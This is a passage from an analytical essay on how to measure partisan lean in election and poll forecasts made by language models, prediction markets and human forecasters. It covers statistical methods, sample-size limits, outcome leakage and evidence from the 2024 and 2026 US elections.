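The correction assumes that the model inflates both parties' probabilities by the same amount, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%. If a model's uninflated estimate for one party is 98%, inflation can add at most two points. If an independent candidate might win, the two parties' probabilities should sum to less than 100%, so a better pair to use is "the Democrat wins" and "someone other than the Democrat wins".

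The corrected 57% still includes any lean the model has. A model that always puts the Democrat ten points too high and the Republican ten points too low passes the consistency check, so its lean can be detected only by comparing its forecasts with election results.

### Inferring the charges from the errors

With many forecasters, a researcher can infer the charges instead of coding them by hand. A winner of a competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, proposed this method for language models in an online forum. The competition had offered $250,000 for a better way of combining the predictions of 500 people on 300 geopolitical questions. Correcting for the forecasters' political biases was among the winner's most effective techniques. The model is

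$$e_{ij} = C_j \cdot B_i$$

where $e_{ij}$ is forecaster $i$'s error on question $j$, $C_j$ is the question's charge and $B_i$ is the forecaster's bias. Both can be lists of several numbers, to allow for more than one kind of bias, but one number each is enough to see how the method works.

The researcher estimates bias by matrix factorisation. The errors go in a table with a row for each forecaster and a column for each question, and an algorithm finds a bias for each row and a charge for each column whose products match the errors as closely as possible. With 500 forecasters and 300 questions, 800 numbers are fitted to up to 150,000 errors, so they can capture only broad patterns, such as one group being too high on the same questions where another is too low. The researcher then subtracts the product of bias and charge from each forecast. For example, a forecaster with a bias of 5 points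 gets a 4-point correction on a question with a charge of 0.8.

The formula leaves out luck, which all forecasters share and which accounts for the largest part of most errors. Suppose three forecasters give a Democrat 58%, 55% and 52%. If the Democrat loses, their errors are +58, +55 and +52. If the Democrat wins, they are −42, −45 and −48. Each error is 3 points from the next in both cases, but the errors themselves depend almost entirely on the result.

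The errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro takes this as evidence that the models share the same failings, which may be partly true. But forecasters who always gave the correct probabilities would also have identical errors, because the same results would surprise all of them.

Applied to raw errors, then, the factorisation may mistake the surprises for a bias. Subtracting the average error on each question, $\bar e_j$, removes them:

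$$e_{ij} - \bar e_j = C_j\,(B_i - \bar B) + \text{noise}$$

This also removes $\bar B$, the average bias, so forecasters with biases of +2, +5 and +8 look the same as forecasters with −3, 0 and +3. The method can show with fairly few questions that one model leans six points further left than another, but it can't show how far either is from neutral. Comparing two analysts who cover the same firm has the same limit. To measure the distance from neutral, the researcher has to go back to the outcomes and average out the surprises over many questions.

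The algorithm doesn't identify which pattern is political, either. The strongest pattern could be a difference in how much forecasters lean toward "yes". The products also stay the same if every charge and every bias changes sign, so the researcher must use some questions or forecasters whose politics are known to determine which sign corresponds to which political side.

### Who picks the questions and who supplies the answers

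Commenters on the proposal doubted that the questions would be free of politics. One example was whether inflation will rise under the Trump administration. That administration would supply the figures, and a commenter pointed out that it had already fired labour statisticians over numbers it disliked. The author replied that a well-written question names its source in advance and that forecasters take its exact terms into account.

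The commenter replied that the question is then really whether the administration will *report* higher inflation. Someone who expects Trump to drive up prices is also more likely to expect doctored statistics, and the two beliefs push the forecast in opposite directions. The author thought they would rarely cancel exactly. If they did, the question's charge would be close to zero, and the only consequence would be that more questions are needed.

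That reply works when the charge comes from measured disagreement between forecasters, but not when a coder assigns +1 just because the question mentions Trump and inflation. In that case the charge is too large, so the estimated skew is too small.

The commenters also expected interested parties to resist questions that might expose a bias they liked. The author replied that biases occur together. Views on the war in Ukraine, for instance, correlate strongly with views on American domestic issues, so dropping every question about Ukraine would not hide a lean. A commenter objected that people would then form alliances to attack whole clusters of related questions. The author's reply holds for a general left–right lean, but less well for a bias confined to one subject.

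Choosing which questions to score distorts the measurement much less if it is done before the outcomes are known. A forecaster whose probabilities are right has an expected error of zero on any set of questions chosen in advance, however partisan the person choosing them. Someone who already knows the results can pick out surprising Republican defeats and make the same forecaster look biased. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes an unintended version of this problem. Researchers who write questions afterwards from news reports get too many events that happened, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen when nobody expected it to.

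### How many questions it takes

For an event with a true chance $q$, the outcome has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. That is 50 points at even odds and 40 points at 80%. The number of independent questions needed to detect a skew of $\delta$ points, when errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a skew of that size if it exists. For a 5-point skew near even odds, $n$ is $(2.8 \times 50 / 5)^2 = 784$. This assumes that half the questions have a charge of +1 and half −1. Questions with no charge help estimate only the yes-tendency, not the skew.

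| Skew to detect | Questions needed against outcomes ($\sigma$ = 50) | Questions needed against market prices ($\sigma$ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 8 |
| 5 points | 784 | 32 |
| 3 points | 2,178 | 88 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 784 |

Most existing data sets of resolved questions are too small to measure skew. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used all 202 questions of a quarterly Metaculus tournament and calculated that it could detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. Even if all 202 questions were political, a skew in forecasts near even odds would have to be about 10 percentage points to be detected.

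Brier scores would be a worse way to detect the skew. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated in *Foresight Arena* that showing a 0.02 advantage over the market's Brier score takes about 350 resolved predictions, and that halving the advantage quadruples the number. A 5-point skew adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score, so by the same rule, detecting it would take more than 22,000 questions.

### Market prices as a yardstick

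The right-hand column of the table uses a market price instead of the outcome. If a model gives the Democrat 60% when Polymarket's price is 54 cents, the gap is 6 points, whoever wins. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 32 independent questions are enough to detect a 5-point skew. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes 126, still far fewer than the 784 needed with outcomes.

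The slope now measures the model's skew minus the market's. If the market is skewed, a model with the same skew looks neutral, and an unbiased model looks skewed in the opposite direction. Polymarket's prices overstated the chance of Russian territorial gains in Ukraine by 3.5 points, according to *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026).

Bets on an election market can lean a different way from the areas the money comes from. In autumn 2024, American election markets priced Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 points above the leading polling models, and critics said the prices reflected the politics of the young men who were betting. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, checked this with trading records from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. They found that 86% of the traders were male and half were under 30. But most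 of the money came from Democratic areas, which had voted 28% Republican on average, and 60% of the money went on Republican positions.

People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home area. Crane and Strumpf conclude that these traders set the prices and bet to make money rather than to support a party.

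Crane and Strumpf's evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks because it consists of daily scores for one event. In the national race, Kalshi and the other markets without a cap on stakes had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for the polling models. These scores correspond to the markets giving Trump about a 57 to 59% chance and the models giving him about 50%. Had Harris won, the markets would have scored worse than the models. A study by Zitzewitz, which Crane and Strumpf cite, is stronger evidence that markets lack partisan bias. It covered markets from 1880 to 2025 and did not find that candidates of the left or the right were overpriced.

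Some market prices are better benchmarks than others. PredictIt capped each trader at $850 per contract, and its traders' bets in 2016 leaned toward their own party. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. Prices on thinly traded contracts may also be less reliable. In 24 House districts where bets totaled less than $250,000, Kalshi did worse than the FiveThirtyEight polling model. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) urges caution based on Clinton and Huang's study of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 campaign.

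Which forecasts are more accurate can also depend on when they are compared. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis of the 2026 midterms in which markets were no more accurate than polling-based forecasts for most of the race but were more accurate near Election Day.

A more serious weakness than partisanship is that political prices sit too close to 50%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with the regression

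$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(y=1) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $p$ is the price. If prices are right, $b$ is 1, and if they are too close to 50%, it is above 1. For politics the average slope was 1.31 on Polymarket and 1.64 on Kalshi. Leaving aside the intercept, a slope of 1.31 means that a political contract at 70 cents pays off about 75% of the time. Between a week and a month before the result, Kalshi's slope was 1.83, and a 70-cent contract was worth about 82.

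Gamblers call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias: bets on unlikely outcomes cost too much and bets on likely ones too little. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) also found it in Polymarket's political contracts, but not in its sports contracts. Market prices can also lean towards "yes". *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that Kalshi's traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolve "no".

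### Hundreds of races, one election

The calculations so far assume that questions are independent, but election questions are not. If the polls understate Republican support nationally, a forecaster who trusted them will overestimate Democrats' chances in hundreds of races at once. Asking about both parties doesn't help, because both answers concern the same race.

When $m$ races in one election have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as

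$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent races. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 400 races to about 19, and no number of races can get above 20. Reaching 784 would then take about 41 national elections, or roughly 80 years of American ones.

The main obstacle is therefore that many questions share one result, not that there are too few questions. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 460 of the 470 congressional seats up for election in 2026 had at least one prediction market, but all of them shared a single national result. Andrew Wilson's *The House Won, Sort Of* (2026) reports that on the eve of that election, Kalshi gave the Democrats about a 93% chance of winning the House and a 74% chance of winning the Senate. They won both. The errors of −7 and −26 points average out to a 16.5-point lean against the Democrats, but this is worthless as evidence of bias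 because the same prices would have shown an 83.5-point lean toward them if they had lost both.

Single upsets are equally uninformative. Fortune (2026) counts a June race as a mispricing because the markets gave the reality-television personality Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of advancing and he did not advance, but 75% forecasts should fail one time in four.

The standard remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the products of the errors of related questions to the usual formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it for tests of language models, but it needs many clusters. If all the questions come from one election, the deviations from the average sum to zero and the clustered standard error falls to almost zero, which suggests near-perfect certainty when it is least justified. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that ForecastBench's tests treat questions as independent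 and may overstate confidence. They expect the variety of subjects to reduce the problem somewhat, but a test made up only of election questions would lack that variety.

Grouping related contracts can reverse a result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost an average of 6.3% when each contract counted equally. When they pooled related contracts, such as those on different candidates in one race, and counted each event equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%.

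Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The dates of the forecasts have to vary, as well as the dates on which the questions resolve, because questions posed in September 2024 about events throughout 2025 all depend on who won the presidency. On those questions, a model that simply assumed a Trump victory would look very accurate, and one that assumed a Harris victory would look heavily skewed, because of a single election that either candidate could have won.

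Market prices reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a model expects a better Democratic year than market prices imply, it will give Democrats higher chances than the market in nearly every race. That could reflect a consistent lean or a one-off judgement about 2026, and 32 races from the same year aren't enough to tell which.

### Caution that looks partisan

Imagine a model with no political lean that is too cautious. When the true chance is 80% it answers 65%, and when the true chance is 20% it answers 35%. In a good year for the Democrats, they are the favourites in 70% of the races. The model is 15 points too low on the Democrat in those races and 15 points too high in the rest, so its average error is

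$$0.7 \times (-15) + 0.3 \times 15 = -6$$

This looks like a 6-point lean toward the Republicans. Two-sided elicitation would not reveal the mistake, because 65% and 35% sum to 100%. Similarly, an overconfident model would appear to lean toward the Democrats. Both faults are plausible, since Li and colleagues found that the Claude models in their Polymarket test converged on hedged forecasts, and they cite another study that found leading models overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions.

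The simplest protection is to use equal numbers of races with Democratic and Republican favourites, matched by how close they are. Alternatively, the researcher can add the charge to Le's regression:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(y_j=1) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(p_j) + d\,c_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's forecast. The slope $b$ accounts for the excess caution, and is 2.24 for the model that answers 65% instead of 80%. The coefficient $d$ is zero if there is no skew and negative if events the left favours happen less often than forecasts of that size normally imply. The regression can separate $b$ from $d$ only if each party is the favourite in a fair number of races.

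Caution can also look like a tendency toward "yes". Only 31% of the political markets in Le's Polymarket data resolved "yes". A model that pulls every forecast toward 50% will forecast too high on average in such a set, even if it doesn't favor "yes". This may explain some of the 7 to 14 points that Spiro measured.

Measuring skew against market prices can create the opposite illusion. At a slope of 1.31, a favourite with an 80% chance of winning trades at about 74 cents, so a perfect forecaster appears to lean 6 points toward whichever party is ahead.

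### Outcomes the model already knows

Past elections would supply the missing data if models didn't already know who won them. Researchers have tried telling models to ignore what they know. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 201 questions that resolved before the earliest of their training cutoffs and 276 that resolved after the latest. The prompt told the models to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, they would have done about equally well on both sets. It closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall, with 33% in politics and geopolitics and 91% in business. Knowledge of well-publicised events is presumably harder to suppress.

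One comparison suggests that the later questions were not simply more difficult. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek's training data reached roughly the end of that quarter, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

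Reading the models' reasoning does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues found that 98.8% of the reasoning from models trained to reason at length stayed within the cutoff, yet these models had larger gaps than the others. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting each rationale into separate claims and allowing only those that could be verified at the time. This is stricter than an instruction in the prompt, but knowing the result could still influence which permitted claims a model emphasises.

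Spiro argues that leakage can't create a directional bias, because it only moves forecasts toward the truth. That holds if the model has memorized both parties' victories equally well. Suppose it gives each party a 50% chance in 100 even races, and each party wins 50, so its average error is zero. Now suppose it has memorized 20 of the Republican victories and none of the Democratic ones, and forecasts those 20 with no error. It underestimates the Democrat's chances by 50 points in each of the 50 Democratic wins and overestimates them by 50 points in each of the other 30 Republican wins. On average it underestimates Democrats by 10 points, so a model with no lean appears to favour Republicans. When the model has memorized both parties' victories equally well, leakage shrinks a real skew toward zero.

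Removing suspicious questions afterwards can make the measurement worse, because it can remove confident successes while keeping confident failures. Spiro dropped the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. This also raised the human forecasters' Brier score from 0.084 to 0.100, which suggests that many of the dropped questions were simply easy.

The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on a resolved question can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. Questions about whether an official will leave office before some distant date have the same flaw if researchers include them as soon as the official resigns. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions for which every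 possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Search engines can also leak information about later events, even when results are limited to older pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the Capitol riot of 2021. A search for candidates in an old election could similarly favour articles about the eventual winners.

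A model's official cutoff date does not reliably mark the end of its training data. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o responded that it had no information about events after October 2023. When the prompt stated that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the date of a Biden–Xi meeting that month, though Paleka and colleagues concede that this might have been a guess. They suggest using only events from at least a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, from after the model's release.

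In their Polymarket test, Li and colleagues left out six months of questions and treated the outcomes of all questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onward as unknown to the models. But they list cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models, so those models' training data may have included some of the outcomes.

Asking only about open questions, as ForecastBench does, avoids these problems. But it is slow if the questions all concern American elections, because under the assumptions above each election adds at most 20 independent observations. Including elections in other countries would add observations faster, and those elections don't share the American swing.

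## Do language models lean toward one party when they forecast elections and polls?

Language models may lean toward one party when they forecast elections and polls, but the evidence is thin and mixed. In 2024, models now several generations old greatly overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity, and one simulation gave her a 95% chance of winning the election, which she lost. For the November 2026 midterms, the few model forecasts that clearly missed erred in the Republicans' favour. Nobody appears to have scored a large set of language models' midterm forecasts by party, and a single election wouldn't be enough to settle the question.

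### Predicting how voters would rate Harris and Trump

The most detailed study of poll predictions is *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026). It analysed answers that an earlier project had collected from language models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. (Riya Parikh is not the Tapan Parikh who led the forced-choice voting test.) The prompt asked the model to predict voters' opinion of a candidate in an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted, by dividing 100% among "favorable", "unfavorable" and "omit". On 23 September 2024, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prediction for Harris was 42% "favorable", 51% "unfavorable" and 7% "omit".

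Parikh and colleagues compared nine model configurations with five national polls conducted between late July and late October by Ipsos, ABC News/Ipsos, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN. The configurations included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and some had internet search.

All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, which showed voters almost evenly split. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave estimates above 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with search came closest to the polls. Search didn't reliably improve the other models' estimates, and the overestimate remained when the researchers averaged each model's answers over seven days.

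The errors for Donald Trump were smaller. The models' forecasts were typically 5 to 8 points too low compared with Quinnipiac and Gallup, and too high compared with the other three polls. The models also agreed with one another much more closely about Trump, with only about 10 points between the highest and lowest average.

The models' measured error depends heavily on which poll they are compared with. ABC and Quinnipiac polled on the same five days in August, yet the models were 10 to 15 points too high on Trump by ABC's figure and too low by Quinnipiac's, so the two polls must have differed by roughly 15 points. One reason may be that ABC surveyed all adults and Quinnipiac surveyed likely voters. The prompt asked about people who had voted, so Quinnipiac is the closer match, but none of the five polls was an exit poll.

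Suppose a model's figure for Harris is 12 points too high. If its figure for Trump is 6 points too low, half the difference between the errors is 9 points, a clear lean toward the Democrats. If its figure for Trump is also 12 points too high, the lean is zero, and the model just overestimates how popular politicians are. Either is possible for the median model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o overestimated Harris by more than 30 points, so it's hard to eliminate their lean by comparing them with a different poll.

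Parikh and colleagues point out that the models were estimating public opinion, so their errors could come from unrepresentative training text and don't necessarily reflect a preference. They also note that errors this unequal suggest the models had more information about Trump, who had been in the news for a decade, than about Harris, who became a candidate only that July. They warn against treating the difference from any one poll as an absolute measure of partisanship.

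The second point explains why the models disagreed about Harris, but it doesn't as easily explain why they all overestimated her ratings. Her ratings had been lower when she was vice president but not yet a candidate, so a model relying on old polls should have guessed too low. Enthusiastic coverage of her late entry might explain the errors of the models with search. Joe Biden would be a useful comparison because he is a Democrat with as long a public record as Trump's, and the data set includes the same question about him. If the models also overestimated his ratings, party would be a better explanation than unfamiliarity.

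Claude 3 Haiku predicted Trump's ratings but declined to predict Harris's, and GPT-4 and the version of Gemini 1.0 Pro without search gave no usable numbers for either. The remaining models may be the ones most likely to state a confident figure. Many of them also repeated the same answer for days (GPT-4o never changed its figure for Trump), so months of daily queries contain far less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

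These errors in predicted poll results are in percentage points of public opinion, which don't convert at a fixed rate into percentage points of a candidate's chance of winning.

### From vote shares to a winner

One attempt at this conversion, *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, dates from the day before the 2024 election. Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) asked a model to give, as a single whole number, the percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each state. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or number, and they used these probabilities as the forecast instead of only the number the model produced. If the model put 30% on "48" and 50% on "49", they took that as a 30% chance of a 48% vote share and a 50% chance of a 49% share.

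The chance that candidate $A$ beats candidate $B$ in a state is then

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sum_{a} P_A(a) \sum_{b<a} P_B(b)$$

where $P_A(a)$ is the probability that $A$ gets $a$ percent. Ties are ignored. Bradshaw and colleagues combined the state results into a distribution of electoral votes, which decide the presidency.

The average forecast gave Harris 303 electoral votes and Trump 235, and the forecasts had Harris winning in 95% of cases. Trump actually won 312 to 226. The signed error on a Harris victory is +95 points, and the Brier score is 0.90. The leading polling models, which had the race close to even, scored about 0.25.

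Much of that confidence comes from the method. Suppose the model assigns Harris 50% of the vote with probability 0.6 and 49% with probability 0.4, and assigns Trump 48% with probability 0.7 and 49% with probability 0.3. Harris leads by only 1.3 points on average, and polls are often wrong by more than that. But she never finishes behind, so her calculated chance of winning is 100% once ties are excluded. The spread of probabilities over possible numbers reflects the model's uncertainty about the next word, which need not match the uncertainty of an election.

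The simulation also treats the states as independent. Suppose a candidate needs to win four of seven equally large states and has a 75% chance in each. The candidate wins the election 93% of the time if the states are independent, but only 75% of the time if they all move together. Real swing states are much closer to moving together, and Trump won all seven in 2024.

So the 95% greatly exaggerates whatever lean the model had, but some lean probably remains. Bradshaw and colleagues report that models generally favoured Democrats in swing states but not in safe ones. This fits Kay and colleagues' explanation for economists' growth forecasts, that prior beliefs matter most where the evidence is weakest. The lean could also be easier to see in swing states, since adding two points to the Democratic vote might change the winner in Pennsylvania but not in California.

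They also simulated contests between five Republican and five Democratic politicians in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The model strongly favoured the Democrats, except that it predicted Trump's win in 2016, a result it had seen in training. Most of these contests never took place, so those forecasts can't be scored against real outcomes. Still, press coverage of one candidate could explain the results for Harris more easily than it could explain an advantage for so many different Democrats.

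The paper doesn't name the model behind its national forecast. An appendix reports results from nearly the same prompts on four sizes of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model family from Meta. The smallest barely distinguished Alabama from California, and only the largest, with 90 billion parameters, gave the two candidates realistic vote shares. The paper mentions GPT-4o only as an example of a model with a training cutoff.

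The model had the 2020 election results in its training data, yet Bradshaw and colleagues offer its "predictions" of that election as evidence that the method works. The average error per state was below half a percentage point for both Biden and Trump, which is closer than any real forecaster gets. The contrast between that accuracy and the model's large miss in 2024 is a clear sign of leakage.

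### What human forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasters who overestimated Democrats in 2024 would have done much better in the midterms of 3 November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. By 5 November they had won or were projected to win 255 to 260 of the 435 House seats. In August, the polling website FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) had predicted a median of 230, with a range of 211 to 253. Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska, which the Associated Press called on 17 November, gave the Democrats 56 Senate seats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

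Almost all forecasters expected a Democratic House and disagreed mainly about the Senate. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists final chances of a Democratic House from 84% at Decision Desk HQ to 98% at FiftyPlusOne, which Morris runs. For a Democratic Senate, Silver Bulletin gave 82%, FiftyPlusOne 79%, Polymarket 76% and *The Economist* about 50%. All of the signed errors (forecast minus outcome) are negative, from −2 to −16 points for the House and from −18 to about −50 for the Senate.

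The polls erred in the same direction. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final surveys of five pollsters in the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated toss-ups. The average error in the margin between the candidates ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Every error of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrat. In 2016 and 2020 the polls underestimated Trump, so a model that copied the polls would have seemed to favour Democrats in those years and Republicans in 2026.

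The best human benchmark for a language model is probably Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which scores forecasts for 16 Senate races from the day before the election. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Good Judgment published these figures before Alaska was decided, assuming Peltola would win, and they are now final.

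The article gives both sets of probabilities for five races, and the Alaska probabilities can be calculated. If Peltola had lost, the squared error on a forecast of $p$ would have been $p^2$ instead of $(1-p)^2$, a difference of $2p-1$. Good Judgment says the superforecasters' average would then have been 0.108, an increase of 0.022. Multiplying that increase by sixteen gives $2p-1 = 0.352$, so $p$ is about 68%. The same calculation gives about 73% for Polymarket.

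| Democrat's chance in | Superforecasters | Signed error | Polymarket | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | −48 | 43% | −57 |
| Kansas | 55% | −45 | 53% | −47 |
| Ohio | 85% | −15 | 74% | −26 |
| Michigan | 84% | −16 | 75% | −25 |
| South Carolina | 30% | −70 | 26% | −74 |
| Alaska (derived) | 68% | −32 | 73% | −27 |

Democrats won all six races, so every error is negative, and the averages of −38 and −43 points can't show whether the forecasts are skewed. Good Judgment chose which races to discuss after the results were known.

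In the first five races, the superforecasters' squared errors add up to 0.97 and Polymarket's to 1.22, a difference of 0.25. Over all 16 races, the difference is about 0.24. The superforecasters' whole advantage therefore comes from five races in which they gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, in a year when Democrats beat expectations. They may have understood those races better, but a forecaster who added a few points to every Democrat's chances out of party loyalty would have gained in the same way.

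### Two elections, two opposite verdicts

Trump won all seven swing states in 2024, and Democrats won all six toss-up Senate races in 2026. Three hypothetical forecasters treat each of these 13 races as close. One gives the Democrat a 50% chance in every race, one gives 60% and one gives 40%.

| Forecast for the Democrat | 2024 signed error | 2024 Brier score | 2026 signed error | 2026 Brier score |
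|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +60 | 0.36 | −40 | 0.16 |
| 50% | +50 | 0.25 | −50 | 0.25 |
| 40% | +40 | 0.16 | −60 | 0.36 |

The forecaster at 60% ranks last in 2024 and first in 2026, although it changed nothing. Judged by signed error, all three forecasters look biased toward Democrats in 2024 and toward Republicans in 2026.

Pooling the two years gives the three forecasters average errors of +14, +4 and −6 points. These are close to their true leans only because the two national results nearly cancelled out. If Republicans had also won the six Senate races, the forecasters would have appeared to lean 60, 50 and 40 points toward the Democrats. The ten-point gap between one forecaster and the next is the same in every case, so two elections are enough to rank forecasters by lean but not to show which one is neutral.

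Daily scores add little information here, as with the 2024 markets. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast for control of the Senate scored better than Kalshi's and Polymarket's on all 95 days from 1 August to the election. But FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a higher chance than the markets did throughout, so the outcome of that one election decided all 95 comparisons.

Scores for individual races are somewhat more informative, because a forecaster must also get the differences between states right. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that the *New York Times* scored forecasts this way and found FiftyPlusOne the most accurate over the whole campaign. But the races still shared a strong national swing toward the Democrats.

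### What language models predicted for the midterms

The midterms were the first American general election since models began to rival the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, Metaculus and Prophet Arena (which compares models' forecasts with market prices) could all have used the midterms to measure partisan skew, but none seems to have published midterm forecasts scored by party. The newest Metaculus results, which Wilson posted on 1 December, cover the summer season and rank bots by overall score.

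In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, an informal test from two weeks before the vote, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, who would win the House, who would win the Senate, and how many governors each party would have. He told them to consult polls, betting markets and his own forecasting model first. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. When he withheld the polls, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

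The first round is weak evidence of the chatbots' own judgement, because the markets already gave the Democrats about a three-in-four chance and a chatbot allowed only one answer would naturally name the favourite. Wheeler describes the result as "one opinion in ten costumes". If a forecast of a Democratic Senate counts as 100% and a forecast of a Republican one as 0%, the average signed error was zero with the polls and −60 points without them.

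The −60 does not necessarily mean that the models lean strongly Republican, though it is not what one would expect from models that favor Democrats. A forced call discards the probability, so a chatbot that gives Republicans a 51% chance answers the same way as one that gives them a 95% chance. Six Republican calls out of ten is also a reasonable result for forecasters without recent information. The Democrats had 47 seats and needed to gain four, and Kalshi's price for a Democratic Senate averaged only 51% between late May and the election. A chatbot that had information only from earlier in the year would have had good grounds for either answer.

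Wheeler's test suggests that the information a model receives can affect its election forecast more than any lean it has, and that a model with access to polls and prices may show no lean simply because it repeats them. To detect a lean in the model itself, a researcher would have to run both versions and ask for probabilities.

An agent that did give probabilities made a much stranger error, estimating a 52.9% chance that Republicans would win both the House and the Senate when the market price was 20%. In Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, a political scientist describes building this trading agent over the winter holidays of 2025–26. It collected political contracts from Kalshi, searched a news database and used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.5 models to estimate probabilities. It ranked the bet on Republicans winning both chambers highest of all its trades.

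Democrats won both chambers, so the contract's outcome is 0. The agent's signed error was 53 points toward the Republicans and the market's was 20, with Brier scores of 0.28 and 0.04. In its written reasoning, the agent stated that the elections had already taken place and that Republicans had won. It had presumably confused 2026 with 2024, when Republicans did win both chambers, so politics had little to do with the error. Putting the current date in the prompt fixed most errors of this kind.

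Anyone who saw only the number would have recorded a large partisan skew. A model that confuses two elections could repeat the mistake across many questions, favouring whichever party won the earlier election. In 2022 the same confusion would have favoured the Democrats, who had won both chambers in 2020.

Models can also answer survey questions in place of voters, which produces "synthetic" survey data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested such data on 14 Senate races. The root-mean-square error on the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.

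That figure doesn't show which party the synthetic data favoured, and the polling errors offer only a weak clue. The largest polling misses in the toss-up races understated Democrats, so synthetic data that resembled the polls but leaned slightly toward the Democrats should have been more accurate than the polls. The actual synthetic data was less accurate. It may have leaned toward the Republicans or overshot in the Democrats' favour, but perhaps most likely it was noisier from state to state. The signed errors for the 14 races would distinguish these possibilities.

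### Primaries and other countries

The Texas Senate primaries of March 2026 could test a model's political judgement but not its partisanship, because candidates competed only within their own party. Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* reports that a team of autonomous agents did far worse at trading on the results than two political scientists who used an AI coding tool to run their own statistical model. The agents were too slow, and some of their arguments were far-fetched. One agent recommended buying contracts on Trump's impeachment, on the theory that the Democratic Senate nomination in Texas would shift control of the Senate. That argument overrates the Democrats' prospects, but it is a single anecdote with no probability attached.

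Evidence from outside the United States is even scarcer. The trading agent from the winter gave Britain's centre-left Labour Party a 4.1% chance of winning the next general election, when the market gave it about 25%. If the market was about right, the agent underestimated Labour's chances by about 21 points, the opposite of what the Harris results would suggest.

According to Free Systems, the model took Labour's poor polls too literally. In Britain, the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its only seat, which makes it hard for a newer party such as Reform UK to turn support in the polls into seats. When the political scientist asked GPT-5.2 the same question, it used many of the same facts but also mentioned the voting system, the long time left before the election and the betting odds. The election does not have to take place until 2029, so the forecast's signed error can't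 be calculated yet.

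## Do a model's home country and news sources tilt its forecasts?

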